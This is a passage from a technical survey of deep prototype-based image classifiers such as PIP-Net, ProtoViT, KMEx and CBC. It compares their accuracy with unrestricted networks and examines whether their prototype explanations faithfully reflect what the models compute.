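PIP-Net therefore learns its prototypes before it sees any labels. The training software makes two altered versions of each image, for instance with different colours, and trains the backbone to assign corresponding patches to the same prototype. For each patch, the backbone outputs one number per prototype, and softmax makes these numbers add up to 1. The loss is minus the logarithm of the dot product of the two versions' outputs. With two prototypes, outputs of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) have a dot product of 0.74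 and a loss of 0.30. The loss is zero only if the backbone assigns the patch entirely to the same prototype in both versions. Another loss term requires every prototype to appear at least once in each training batch, because otherwise the network could assign every patch to one prototype.

PIP-Net then learns how much each prototype counts towards each class. A prototype's presence score is its highest value over all patches, between 0 and 1, and a class's score is the weighted sum of the presence scores. The weights can't be negative, and most are zero. About ten prototypes matter for a typical bird photograph, and four of them support the predicted species. If no part of the image matches a prototype, all scores stay near zero and the network can leave the image unclassified.

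The prototypes are weight vectors in the backbone's last layer and are not projected onto training patches. Users see the training patches that activate each prototype most strongly. These patches are examples of what the prototype responds to, whereas in ProtoPNet the displayed patch is the prototype itself.

#### ProtoViT: flexible parts on a transformer

The networks above use convolutional backbones, which apply small filters across the image. *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (Ma, Donnelly and colleagues, 2024) presents ProtoViT, which uses a vision transformer instead. This kind of network cuts the image into square patches and exchanges information between them.

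A ProtoViT prototype consists of up to four pieces, which can shift relative to each other to match birds in different poses. The matching procedure first finds the piece and image patch with the highest cosine similarity and removes both from the search. It then repeats this for the remaining pieces, but only among patches next to the last match. The prototype's similarity score is the sum of its pieces' similarities. An extra stage of training removes pieces that don't fit with the others, and the network scales up the sum to compensate. If three of four pieces remain, with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 2.4 × 4/3 = 3.2.

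Ma and colleagues kept projection, although ProtoPFormer, an earlier transformer version, had dropped it because it reduced accuracy. They argue that without projection or a similar mechanism, even the training patch nearest to a prototype may be arbitrarily far from it, so showing that patch doesn't explain the decision.

Other methods add prototypes to a trained backbone without retraining it. *OPAL* (2026) points out that the features the backbone has learned limit the quality of these prototypes, and instead trains its network in a single stage.

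### Most of these classification layers are RBF networks

ProtoPNet's last steps add up weighted similarities, as an RBF network does, with prototypes as the centres and the logarithmic similarity in place of the usual Gaussian. ProtoPNet also compares each prototype only with its closest patch. Saralajew and colleagues reviewed a dozen deep prototype networks and found that almost all of them use an RBF network with some restrictions as their classification layer. ProtoTree uses a decision tree instead, and PIP-Net replaces distances with dot products. They note that if this kind of classification layer defines a deep prototype network, the first was LeNet5, a digit recogniser from 1998 that compared its internal features with a stored model of each class.

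This relationship helps explain why such networks can often detect unfamiliar inputs. If an image is far from every prototype, all similarities are close to zero. ProtoPNet then assigns each of the 200 species a probability of about 0.5%, which indicates that the prediction is uncertain. This only works if the backbone places unfamiliar images far from the prototypes.

As in other RBF networks, a prototype with a large weight can count for more than one that matches the input better. ProtoPNet penalises only the weights between a prototype and other classes, and PIP-Net forbids negative weights but sets no upper limit. In a PIP-Net trained on CUB, Saralajew and colleagues found an average weight of 14.1 for the blue jay and 8.7 for the green jay. With these weights, a blue jay part with a presence score of 0.6 would add 8.5 points to its class, while a green jay part with a score of 0.8 would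 add only 7.0. Saralajew and colleagues therefore replaced PIP-Net's last layer with CBC, which limits the weights.

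## How close do deep prototype networks come to unrestricted networks?

Replacing a backbone's last layer with a nearest-prototype rule barely lowers accuracy when the backbone has already learned the task. Accuracy can drop more when the prototypes represent parts of an image, or when the backbone has never trained on the task. Two recent comparisons on CUB, the usual bird benchmark, don't include an unrestricted network, so they don't show how large the drop is on that dataset.

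In an unrestricted network, the last layer can put any weights on the backbone's features. For a fair comparison, both networks need the same backbone and the same pre-training on a large general collection of images. They also need the same cropping, because a photograph cropped to the bird is easier to classify than one that is mostly background.

### Replacing the last layer of a trained network

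Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2024), in *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*, kept all of these the same. Their method, KMEx, converts a trained network in two steps:

1. For each class, a clustering algorithm called k-means sorts the internal features of the training images into a few groups. The centre of each group becomes a prototype.
2. The nearest-prototype rule replaces the last layer.

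The backbone does not change, so any difference in accuracy comes from the new rule. The backbone was a ResNet34, which describes each image by 512 numbers. Each class had five prototypes, except in CelebA, which has only two classes and had 20 for each. The researchers also trained a version of ProtoPNet on the same type of backbone, with prototypes for whole images instead of parts. These are the average accuracies over five runs:

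| Dataset | ResNet34 | KMEx | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 92.4% | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 92.6% | 92.4% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 85.6% | 85.3% | 84.9% |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 91.8% | 91.9% | 88.1% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 86.5% | 86.6% | 87.8% |
| CelebA (faces) | 98.5% | 98.3% | 98.1% |

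KMEx never falls more than 0.3 percentage points below the ordinary network. ProtoPNet, which trains the backbone together with the prototypes, varies more, from 1.8 points above the ordinary network to 3.7 points below it.

KMEx should lose little accuracy because an ordinary last layer is a linear classifier, so training forces the backbone to move the classes into regions that straight borders can separate. With ten classes and 512 features, even one prototype per class could reproduce any such set of borders. The nearest-prototype rule therefore loses no expressiveness here, and the remaining differences come from where k-means puts the prototypes.

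This experiment shows that prototypes can preserve the accuracy of a given network, but not that they match the best networks, because this ResNet34 reached 85.6% on CIFAR-10, 13 points below the vision transformer in the next experiment.

### Prototypes on frozen features

Training takes less computation if a pre-trained backbone is frozen, meaning that its weights are left unchanged. Only the prototypes then depend on the new task. Angelov, Kangin and Zhang tested this in *IDEAL* with a vision transformer. They clustered the features of the training images with k-means, using one prototype for every ten images, and applied the nearest-prototype rule. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same transformer by continuing to train all its weights on the new task.

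| Dataset | Fine-tuned transformer | Prototypes on frozen features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.5% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 90.3% | 79.1% |
| STL-10 | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (breeds) | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 96.3% | 94.5% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 95.2% | 91.4% |

The gap ranges from zero to 11 points, but the model in the second column both uses prototypes and lacks fine-tuning, so either could explain the gap. Angelov and colleagues separated the two effects on the CIFAR datasets by placing prototypes on the fine-tuned backbone. This model reached 98.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 90.5% on CIFAR-100, the same as the ordinary network within the margin of error, so the frozen features caused the loss.

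The same experiment shows that the choice of prototypes matters little once the backbone has been fine-tuned. With randomly chosen training images as prototypes, accuracy was 98.6% on CIFAR-10 and 89.9% on CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning packs the features of each class so tightly together that almost any image from the class can serve as its prototype. A deep prototype network can therefore match an unrestricted one even if its prototypes are arbitrary, so high accuracy is not evidence that the prototypes are informative. The choice matters more on frozen features, where random prototypes reached 72.4% on CIFAR-100, almost seven points less than k-means prototypes.

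The prototypes in the table are also hard to show. CIFAR-10 has about 5,000 of them, one for every ten images, and each is an average of several images' features, not an image. Replacing each average with the nearest real image lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.6% to 94.0%. Having the nine nearest prototypes vote raised it to 95.3%, but an explanation then has to show nine images instead of one.

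Frozen backbones have practical advantages. On CIFAR-10, the frozen model was ready in about 15 minutes, while the fine-tuned one took four and a half hours. Fine-tuning can also make features less useful for other tasks. Fine-tuning the same transformer on CIFAR-10 lowered the accuracy its features gave on CIFAR-100 from 79.1% to 73.5%.

A frozen model can also learn new classes without forgetting old ones, because adding prototypes leaves the existing ones in place. When the classes of CIFAR-100 arrived ten at a time, a large frozen transformer ended at 82.2% accuracy, compared with 65.9% for the best earlier method. Much of that lead probably comes from the backbone, since the same procedure with a ResNet-50 reached only 64.2%. Older backbones generally work poorly with this approach. Frozen features from VGG-16, a convolutional network, gave between 60% and 80% on CIFAR-10, depending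 on the method used to select prototypes.

#### The same frozen features, different rules

We can measure how much the prototype rule itself reduces accuracy on frozen features only if the competing classifiers use the same features. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026) made this comparison in *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, using images from inside the digestive tract. A frozen transformer cuts each image into 196 patches. Their method compares every patch with prototypes of normal and abnormal tissue and rates each similarity as low, medium or high. It then applies rules such as "if the patch is highly similar to this abnormal prototype and not to that normal one, it is abnormal". The method classifies the image as abnormal if it classifies at least half of the patches as abnormal.

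On images from a swallowed capsule camera, the prototype rules had an AUC of 0.80, while a linear classifier and a support vector machine (SVM) both had 0.83. All three used features from a transformer pre-trained on endoscopy images. With features from one pre-trained on ordinary photographs, the gap doubled, to 0.78 against 0.84.

The pattern is the same for outlining polyps. Results are measured by the Dice score, which is 1 if the predicted and true outlines coincide and 0 if they do not overlap. With medical pre-training, the prototype rules scored 0.82 and the competitors 0.84. With pre-training on ordinary photographs, the prototype rules scored 0.64, the linear classifier 0.71 and the SVM 0.72.

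The prototype rules thus lost more accuracy when the features suited the task less well. This makes sense because when the features do not separate the classes cleanly, accuracy depends more on where the boundary lies. A linear classifier can adjust its boundary to reduce errors, whereas clustering places prototypes where the data are dense, regardless of errors. Using more prototypes helped; in one series of tests, raising the number per class from 5 to 15 increased the AUC from 0.78 to 0.85.

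Vasilakakis and Iakovidis call their method's accuracy comparable to its competitors', but a loss of three to six AUC points may still matter when doctors use a system to screen patients. The gap might be wider against a fine-tuned network, which they did not test.

#### Limiting how far the backbone can stretch distances

Designers can extend the robustness guarantees of shallow prototype models to deep ones by limiting how much the backbone stretches distances. If it never stretches one by more than a factor L, called its Lipschitz constant, a GLVQ model on top of it is safe against any change to the pixels shorter than

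ε = (d⁻ − d⁺)/(2L)

Here d⁺ and d⁻ are the distances to the nearest right and wrong prototypes, now measured in the internal space. If d⁺ = 1 and d⁻ = 3, the guaranteed length is 1 when L = 1, but only 0.01 when L = 100. The limit has to apply to every layer because stretching multiplies from layer to layer. Ten layers that can each double a distance allow L = 1,024.

Limiting L does not by itself restrict which decisions are possible, because dividing all features and prototypes by the same number lowers L without changing any decision. But the division also shrinks the gap d⁻ − d⁺ by the same factor, so the guarantee gets no stronger. To strengthen it, training has to find features that keep the classes far apart despite the limit. That can conflict with accuracy when images from different classes are nearly identical, as with two similar species of bird.

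### Birds, cars and pets

Most work on deep prototype networks uses part-prototypes and tests them on classes that differ only in details. Saralajew and colleagues (AAAI 2025) presented results for bird species (CUB), car models, and cat and dog breeds. Their own network replaces the last layer of PIP-Net with classification-by-components (CBC), which counts both present and absent parts as evidence.

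| Model | Backbone | Birds | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | ResNet50 | 82.0% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt-tiny | 84.3% | 88.2% | 92.0% |
| ProtoPool | Convolutional | 85.5% | 88.9% | 87.2% |
| ProtoViT | CaiT-XXS 24 (transformer) | 85.8% | 92.4% | 93.3% |
| CBC | ResNet50 | 83.3% | 92.7% | 90.1% |
| CBC | ConvNeXt-tiny | 87.8% | 93.0% | 93.9% |

CBC with ConvNeXt-tiny has the highest accuracy on all three datasets, but the comparison doesn't include ConvNeXt-tiny with an ordinary last layer, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy a user loses by choosing CBC.

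The differences between prototype networks are also hard to interpret, because the backbone affects accuracy as much as the prototype method does. Replacing ResNet50 with ConvNeXt-tiny raises accuracy on birds by 2.3 points for PIP-Net and 4.5 points for CBC. CBC leads ProtoViT by only 2.0 points, and the two have different backbones, since only PIP-Net and CBC share theirs.

*Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) reached 81.69% on CUB with DenseNet-161, a convolutional network that many earlier prototype papers used. This is lower than some earlier results with other backbones, but with DenseNet-161, ProtoPNet reached only 76.13% and two of its successors 74.40% and 76.68%.

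Lin and Wright wanted to stop prototypes from duplicating each other. In one of their examples, six of ProtoPNet's ten prototypes for a species showed nearly the same wing pattern. Their network, DAPL, adds an attention layer after the backbone, with ten separate parts, called heads, that combine information from across the image in different ways. DAPL compares each of a species' ten prototypes with the output of only one head, so the prototypes tend to specialise. This version reached 81.57% accuracy, and adding a penalty for matching the background instead of the bird raised it to 81.69%.

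The background penalty worked best when it was not too strict. Accuracy peaked at 82.02% when the penalty allowed about 20% to 25% of a prototype's activity to fall outside the bird. Pushing the prototypes to differ more from each other did not always improve accuracy. The most varied version without the background penalty scored 80.20%, below the 81.57% of a somewhat less varied version.

DAPL's five-point lead over ProtoPNet may come from its attention layer, which makes the network more powerful, rather than from its prototypes. The right baseline would be a DenseNet-161 with the same attention layer and an ordinary last layer, but the main comparison includes no unrestricted network.

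### Why did the positive-only model fail?

To find out why CBC was more accurate than PIP-Net, Saralajew and colleagues trained a version of PIP-Net, with the ConvNeXt-tiny backbone, that could use only the presence of parts as evidence. They did this by forcing the weights of each class to be positive and add up to 1. Accuracy fell to 28.6% on birds, 25.3% on cars and 69.5% on pets. They concluded that CBC's advantage comes from negative reasoning, which uses the absence of parts as evidence.

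PIP-Net is a reason to doubt this, because it also uses only positive evidence on the same backbone and reaches 84.3% accuracy on birds. The only stated difference is that its weights need not add up to 1.

This difference hardly affects which decisions the model can represent. Suppose that PIP-Net's weights add up to 14 for the blue jay and 9 for the green jay. Adding a component that never appears in any image, with a weight of 5 for the green jay, brings both totals to 14. Dividing all the weights by 14 then makes each class add up to 1. The scores keep the same order for every image, because the new component always contributes zero and the division scales all classes equally. The same method works for 200 classes, so with one spare component the positive-only model could make the same decisions as PIP-Net. The collapse must therefore come mainly from training.

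The loss function is a likely cause. If the restricted model kept PIP-Net's cross-entropy loss, training had to work with scores between 0 and 1. Even if the right species scored 1 and the other 199 scored 0, softmax would give the right one a probability of only

e / (e + 199) = 1.3%

Cross-entropy pushes down the score of each wrong class in proportion to that class's probability. With scores between 0 and 1, one wrong class can be at most e ≈ 2.7 times as probable as another. For a photograph of a crow, training would therefore push down the score for a raven, which looks almost the same, at most 2.7 times as hard as the score for a hummingbird. With the 37 breeds in the pet dataset, the highest possible probability is 7%, which may partly explain why the collapse was milder there.

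Two other results also point to training. On MNIST, changing the loss removed most of the shallow positive-only model's disadvantage. With the ResNet50 backbone, Saralajew and colleagues observed that CBC rarely used negative reasoning, yet it still beat PIP-Net by 1.3 points on birds, 6.2 on cars and 1.6 on pets. Something else must account for much of that gain, perhaps CBC's margin loss. Training the positive-only model with the same margin loss would show how much negative reasoning adds. On birds with ConvNeXt-tiny, it can hardly add more than the 3.5 points separating PIP-Net and CBC, and certainly not the 59 points that the ablation suggests.

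### What a layer of part-prototypes leaves out

Elhadri and colleagues list uncompetitive accuracy among the reasons why people still prefer black boxes to part-prototype models. They trace it to the layer in which the network compares the image with its prototypes. Everything the network knows about the image must pass through a fixed number of similarity scores, each for a local feature of fixed size. This leaves out several kinds of information:

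- **Number.** A bird with two white wing bars gets the same score as a bird with one.
- **Position.** The scores do not record where the parts are in relation to each other. A red patch above a black one and a red patch below it can produce the same scores.
- **Hierarchy.** A wing consists of feathers, but the network treats a wing prototype and a feather prototype as unrelated.

The weighted sum after the prototype layer adds a further limit. Suppose a species has either a red head or a red tail, but never both, and the network has one prototype for each. The network accepts a bird if the weighted sum exceeds some threshold t. It must reject a bird with neither part, so t is at least 0. It must accept a bird with only one of them, so each weight is greater than t. The two weights together then also exceed t, so the network wrongly accepts a bird with both. A decision tree such as ProtoTree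 avoids this problem because it can check for a red tail after it has found a red head. A weighted sum needs an extra prototype, such as one that covers both parts at once.

The backbone can overcome some of these limits. Its features for one patch usually depend on a much larger area of the image, so a single feature could in principle respond to "two wing bars" or "red above black". The network would then classify such birds correctly, but its explanation would show only a small patch of wing.

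Elhadri and colleagues suggest loosening the restrictions. Prototypes could come from several layers of the backbone, so that some stand for colours and others for whole parts, and they could vary in size and shape. A graph neural network, which works on objects and the connections between them, could represent how the parts are arranged. Training could also add and remove prototypes instead of keeping their number fixed. Each of these changes would make the model more expressive but give users more to read.

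### When the form of the prototype is the limit

*Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (Narayanan and Bergen, 2026) shows experimentally how much the form of the prototypes can matter. Scientific images often have several channels that measure different things, such as cloud cover and wind speed. A standard prototype describes all the channels at once, so a new image has to match it in every channel.

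The researchers built an artificial task from MNIST digits in which this is a handicap. Each image has three channels and is divided into four quarters. The first channel shows the same random digit in every quarter and is always irrelevant to the answer. The second shows an even digit and the third an odd digit, both on the same side of the image. The correct answer is the even digit if they are on the right and the odd digit if they are on the left.

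Narayanan and Bergen trained three networks with the same kind of encoder, on 8,640 images. On 1,200 test images, their accuracies were:

- 93.7% for an ordinary network
- 68.5% for a standard prototype network
- 97.8% for a network with separate prototypes for each channel

The number of possible combinations explains the poor result in the middle. When the answer is 2, the irrelevant channels can contain any of ten digits and any of five odd digits, which makes 50 combinations. A prototype that covers all three channels closely matches only one of these combinations, while a prototype for the second channel alone needs to match only the 2. Shallow models had a similar problem when they needed a separate prototype for every combination of signs, and a different kind of prototype solves the problem in both cases.

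The 97.8% result is weaker evidence that prototypes can beat an ordinary network. Narayanan and Bergen designed the task so that each answer depends on a single channel, and gave the third network a structure that fits this rule. They also tuned the settings only lightly, by hand, so a better-regularised ordinary network might have closed the four-point gap.

On real data, the three kinds of network were much closer in accuracy. One task was to recognise the phase of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a band of cloud and rain that moves eastwards over the Indian and Pacific Oceans. The ordinary network was right on 52.5% of days, the standard prototype network on 51.5% and the channel-specific one on 55.3%. The test covered 1,095 days from three years, and neighbouring days have similar weather, so these differences could be due to chance. On satellite images of ten kinds of land use, accuracy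 was 94.5% for the ordinary network, 93.2% for the standard prototype network and 92.6% for the channel-specific one.

For the satellite images, the researchers also added channel-specific prototypes to an encoder already trained on the task in an ordinary network. With the encoder frozen, accuracy was 87.0%, a loss of 7.5 points. KMEx, which also leaves a trained backbone unchanged, never lost more than 0.3 points. The difference probably comes from what the prototypes describe. KMEx compares whole images, using the features that the original last layer relied on. The satellite model finds the best-matching patch in each of 13 channels separately, and the encoder had not learned to make single patches informative. Letting the encoder adapt to the prototypes raised accuracy to 91.7%.

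This suggests a trade-off between how specific prototypes are and how easily they can be added to a trained network. Whole-image prototypes require little change to the network, but they don't show which part of the image mattered. Prototypes for parts or channels are more specific, but the backbone has to be trained to work with them.

### Text and other kinds of data

Most of this evidence comes from images. Elhadri and colleagues screened 1,395 papers that cite ProtoPNet and selected 53 on part-prototype models, published in leading venues between 2019 and 2025. Of these, 42 cover images, four cover sequences and two cover text. Graphs, sound, video, combined images and text, and other mixed data have one paper each.

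Even for images, the tests are narrow, mostly using balanced datasets with exactly one label per image. Many backbones are also built for images of 224 × 224 pixels, while a mammogram has millions of pixels and a scanned tissue slide can have billions. In the literature, Elhadri and colleagues also found slow and unstable training and a loss of accuracy when images are noisy or altered. A network that matches its unrestricted counterpart on CUB might therefore still do worse than it on medical images.

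In text, a part could be a word, a phrase or a sentence. Whole sentences are the easiest for people to read, and some linguists have set out what makes a sentence prototypical. The conditions that Elhadri and colleagues quote include being an affirmative statement in the active voice. The paper on ProtoryNet, a text classifier, calls for models that enforce such conditions mathematically. Smaller parts can mislead, because a review that calls a film "not good" contains the word "good". A model that only detects which parts are present would need a separate prototype for the negated phrase, or a backbone that represents "good" differently after "not".

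Part-prototype models are classifiers, so their accuracy does not indicate whether the approach would work for large models that generate text or images. The closest comparison is the small GPT-2 that Baek and colleagues trained with harmonic loss. It predicted text about as well as the ordinary version. Each of its prototypes stands only for a word or part of a word, so the model can show which words were close to being chosen. It cannot show a typical text that its choice was based on, whereas a prototype classifier can show a typical bird.

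## Do prototype explanations show what the model computed?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computed. The last step of a deep prototype network is easy to report faithfully, because each class score is usually a weighted sum of similarities to prototypes. But users normally see only a few of those similarities, with pictures of the matching parts, and both the selection and the pictures can mislead them.

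### Similar to the network but not to the eye

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) that people can follow ProtoPNet's reasoning only if patches that look similar to a person also have similar internal features, and vice versa. They tested both directions on the bird photographs in CUB.

For the first half, they took a photograph that the network classified correctly and a prototype that matched it in a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. An algorithm then adjusted the pixels to lower the similarity there and raise it elsewhere, changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, which is too little for people to see. In one example, the network still classified the bird correctly but now matched the head prototype to its stomach, with a higher similarity than the original match on the head.

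Hoffmann and colleagues tried this on 200 photographs, using the five best-matching prototypes for each. They moved at least one prototype in 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and in 93.0% with a ResNet-34. Adversarial training, which trains the network on deliberately altered images, reduced these shares to 34.0% and 27.0%, respectively. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% with the ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with the ResNet-34.

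Such carefully designed noise doesn't occur by accident, so this weakness matters mainly where someone has a motive to tamper with images. The second experiment used JPEG compression, which is much more common. It shrinks image files and leaves faint traces. The researchers picked 100 of the 200 species at random and heavily compressed all the training photographs of those species. The ResNet-34 network classified 82.1% of the test photographs correctly when they had the same pattern of compression, but 46.1% when they were the originals, which look almost identical. With the other two backbones, accuracy fell by 31 and 35 percentage points.

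The network had evidently learned to use the compression traces as a clue. They reveal which half of the species a bird belongs to, which probably explains why the accuracy of 82.1% is higher than the 79.6% that the same kind of network reached with clean training data. The explanations did not show this. They showed a bird's part next to a similar-looking part of a training photograph, so a user would have assumed that the match was based on shape or colour. Removing the compression lowered the similarities sharply and changed which prototypes matched best.

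Compressing a random half of the training images, regardless of species, made the similarities more stable, though not completely stable. Accuracy was then 77.7% on the original photographs and 76.6% on the partly compressed set. This remedy reduces accuracy far less than adversarial training does, but the designers have to know about the misleading clue in advance. In a hospital, the clue could be the type of scanner, if most of the ill patients in the training data came from one clinic. Hoffmann and colleagues accept that prototype explanations are useful in general, but warn that such errors are harder to notice in medical images than in pictures of birds.

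### The highlighted patch may not drive the score

ProtoPNet marks the matching part by enlarging its 7 × 7 similarity map, which only works if each cell of the map describes the corresponding part of the photograph. But each layer of the backbone combines information from neighbouring positions, so after many layers a single cell can depend on the whole image.

Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) prove in *Keep the Faith* that the map can point to the wrong corner, using a 3 × 3 image in which only the top left pixel is on.

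1. The first layer moves everything one step down and one step to the right, so the active value is now in the centre.
2. The second layer makes the same move but keeps only every other position, which leaves a 2 × 2 map with its bottom right cell active.
3. Enlarging this map highlights the bottom right of the image, where every pixel was off.

Real backbones are unlikely to be this extreme, so Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured how much the area outside the highlighted box matters in practice, in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For each CUB test photograph, they found the best-matching prototype and drew a box around the tenth of the image with the highest similarity. They then altered only the pixels outside the box, using an algorithm that reduced the prototype's similarity as much as possible. If the box contained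 everything that mattered, the similarity would not change.

They also tried two remedies during training. The first is an alignment loss, which penalises any difference between an image's similarity map and the map the network produces when everything outside the highlighted area is hidden. The second covers random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise, so that the network learns to rely on smaller areas. The table shows the results with a ResNet-34 backbone. TesNet is similar to ProtoPNet but compares patches with prototypes by dot product instead of distance.

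| Network | Loss of similarity | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet with remedies | 1.7% | 76.5% | 74.0% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| ProtoTree with remedies | 1.7% | 82.9% | 78.0% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoPool with remedies | 8.4% | 81.2% | 77.4% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 81.6% | 75.8% |
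| TesNet with remedies | 0.1% | 82.6% | 81.5% |

ProtoPNet's best match lost almost a quarter of its similarity on average, although nothing inside the box had changed. The remedies nearly eliminated this loss without reducing accuracy on the original images. The alignment loss lengthens training by about 40%, whereas covering rectangles adds almost no training time and was enough by itself for TesNet. ProtoPool benefited least, and its highlighted box still moved about as much as before.

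These figures are a worst case, because the algorithm searched for the most damaging changes. They show that the surroundings can influence the score, but not how much they do in a typical photograph.

Wolf and colleagues' method, ProtoPFaith, leaves the backbone's spatial mixing unchanged and estimates a Shapley value for each pixel. If the pixels of a photograph are added to a blank image in random order, a pixel's Shapley value is the average change in the distance to the prototype when that pixel is added. The values for all pixels add up exactly to the difference between the distances for the photograph and the blank image, which isn't true of ProtoPNet's maps. There are too many possible orders to evaluate, so the method approximates the values. It also drops the logarithm from ProtoPNet's similarity formula so that each distance contributes proportionally to the class score.

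To compare the two kinds of map, they took the training photograph that each prototype came from, where the distance to the prototype is zero, and removed the pixels that the map rated most important. A larger increase in distance means the map better identified the pixels that matter. On CUB, a score for this increase was 3.72 for the Shapley maps and 0.0004 for ProtoPNet's own maps. The test favors Shapley maps, since their values are defined by the effect of adding and removing pixels, but the gap was more than a thousandfold on all three datasets, which is too large to dismiss.

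Wolf and colleagues concede that the more faithful Shapley maps are harder to interpret. On bird images, they covered most of the bird's head and body and a lot of the background. On chest X-rays, ProtoPNet's maps placed almost all pneumonia prototypes outside the relevant anatomy. The Shapley maps included parts of the lungs, but also the heart and spine, and looked much the same for most prototypes. However, if a "beak" prototype depends on the whole bird, a map that highlights only the beak is wrong.

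The training remedies therefore seem better for a network whose explanations people will use, because they make the computation match the picture. Shapley maps are more useful for checking an existing network.

### When a weaker match decides

Even with correct pictures, the prototype that matches best may not determine the class. In the earlier example of ProtoPNet's scoring, a photograph had a similarity of 2.40 to a woodpecker's head and 0.69 to a sparrow's head, and both prototypes had a weight of 1. Suppose that training had given the sparrow prototype a weight of 4 instead:

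- woodpecker: 1 × 2.40 = 2.40
- sparrow: 4 × 0.69 = 2.77

The network now predicts a sparrow, with a probability of 59%. An explanation that listed the matches by similarity would put the woodpecker first. One that included the weights would be faithful, but would no longer support the simple idea that the bird is a sparrow because it looks like one.

Saralajew and colleagues found a real case in PIP-Net, whose weights have no upper limit. The network classified a fish crow as a common raven. The best-matching prototype was a patch of feathers that correctly indicated a crow, but the prototype for a hook-like beak, typical of ravens, had a higher weight despite its lower similarity.

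Their remedy is a version of classification-by-components (CBC) in which no component can contribute more than its share of a class's evidence. An earlier version without this limit divided the evidence by the total weight in use, so it could assign a class a probability of 100% from almost no evidence.

CBC doesn't guarantee that the class with the best match wins, though. Suppose the woodpecker class weights a head and a wing equally, while the sparrow class relies entirely on a head. In a photograph, the detection probabilities are 0.8 for the woodpecker's head, 0.1 for its wing and 0.5 for the sparrow's head. The woodpecker's probability is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, so the sparrow wins with 0.5. Unlike in the PIP-Net case, the reason is easy to state: the bird lacks a woodpecker's wing.

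CBC also uses negative reasoning, in which the absence of a part can count as evidence for a class, so a complete explanation has to include absent parts as well as matching ones. In one of Saralajew and colleagues' examples, the network identified a vermilion flycatcher partly by its pointed beak and partly by the absence of a cardinal's broad beak.

### Prototypes that someone could swap

Prototypes in a shallow model can move without changing any decision. Prototypes in a deep network are even less constrained, because the backbone can learn to place a bird's features close to almost any prototype.

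*Birds look like cars* (2025) tested how far this freedom goes by training ProtoViT, the transformer-based prototype network, to classify the birds of CUB with prototypes from unrelated pictures. Compared with genuine prototypes, those from bird species outside the dataset reduced accuracy by 3.5 points on average, and those from photographs of cars reduced it by about 12.5. Ten more rounds of training, designed to hide the swap, narrowed these gaps to about 1.5 and 3.5 points. In one case, a car prototype seemed to match a bird because both were orange.

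An explanation that compares a bird with a car obviously makes no sense, but prototypes from other birds are more worrying because they look plausible. A company could choose reassuring pictures for a medical system in the same way, and doctors would see plausible explanations showing cases from which the system had learned nothing about the disease.

An auditor with access to the training data could detect such a swap. Because ProtoViT normally uses projection, the auditor could check that every prototype exactly matches patches from a training photograph. This check would confirm where the picture came from, but not that the network compares it with new photographs the way a person would.

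### Different runs, different prototypes

Training a network twice from different random starting points can produce two different sets of prototypes with nearly the same accuracy. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) trained several networks four times each, each time on a different three quarters of the training data. On CUB, PIP-Net's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points between runs, but it used an average of 858 prototypes, with a standard deviation of 77. ProtoPNet's accuracy varied by 1.3 points, and 1,348 ± 147 of its prototypes were active in an average photograph.

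This evidence is indirect. The researchers counted prototypes but did not match them across runs, and some of the variation comes from the different training data. However, the experiments on swapped prototypes support the same conclusion, as does Angelov and colleagues' success with randomly chosen prototypes, which suggests that two runs can be accurate without using the same prototypes.

Training can also fail to find distinct prototypes. Wolf and colleagues saw duplicate prototypes in their bird and dog networks. In one network for detecting pneumonia, all the prototypes of each class appeared to have merged into one, though the network still reached a balanced accuracy of 79.8%. Saralajew and colleagues report that training deep CBC networks can be sensitive to pre-training and the starting values.

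Explanations from different training runs can disagree and still be faithful. If one network relies on a bird's beak and another on its wing, each explanation can be correct about its own network. It would be a mistake, though, to conclude from the first that the beak is what distinguishes the species. Prototypes therefore need to recur across runs when a researcher uses them to learn about a disease, but not when an auditor wants to understand one particular system.

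Shallow models offer a partial solution. Ghosh and colleagues averaged the prototypes of many runs, which works because each coordinate means the same thing in every model. In deep networks, each run creates a different internal space, so averaging prototype coordinates across runs would be meaningless.

### How many prototypes does it take to guarantee a prediction?

ProtoPNet explains a prediction by showing a fixed number of the prototypes that best match the image. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) shows that two images can have the same explanation and still belong to different classes. In its example, a network with five prototypes distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins. The last two columns give the prototypes' similarities to two images.

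| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

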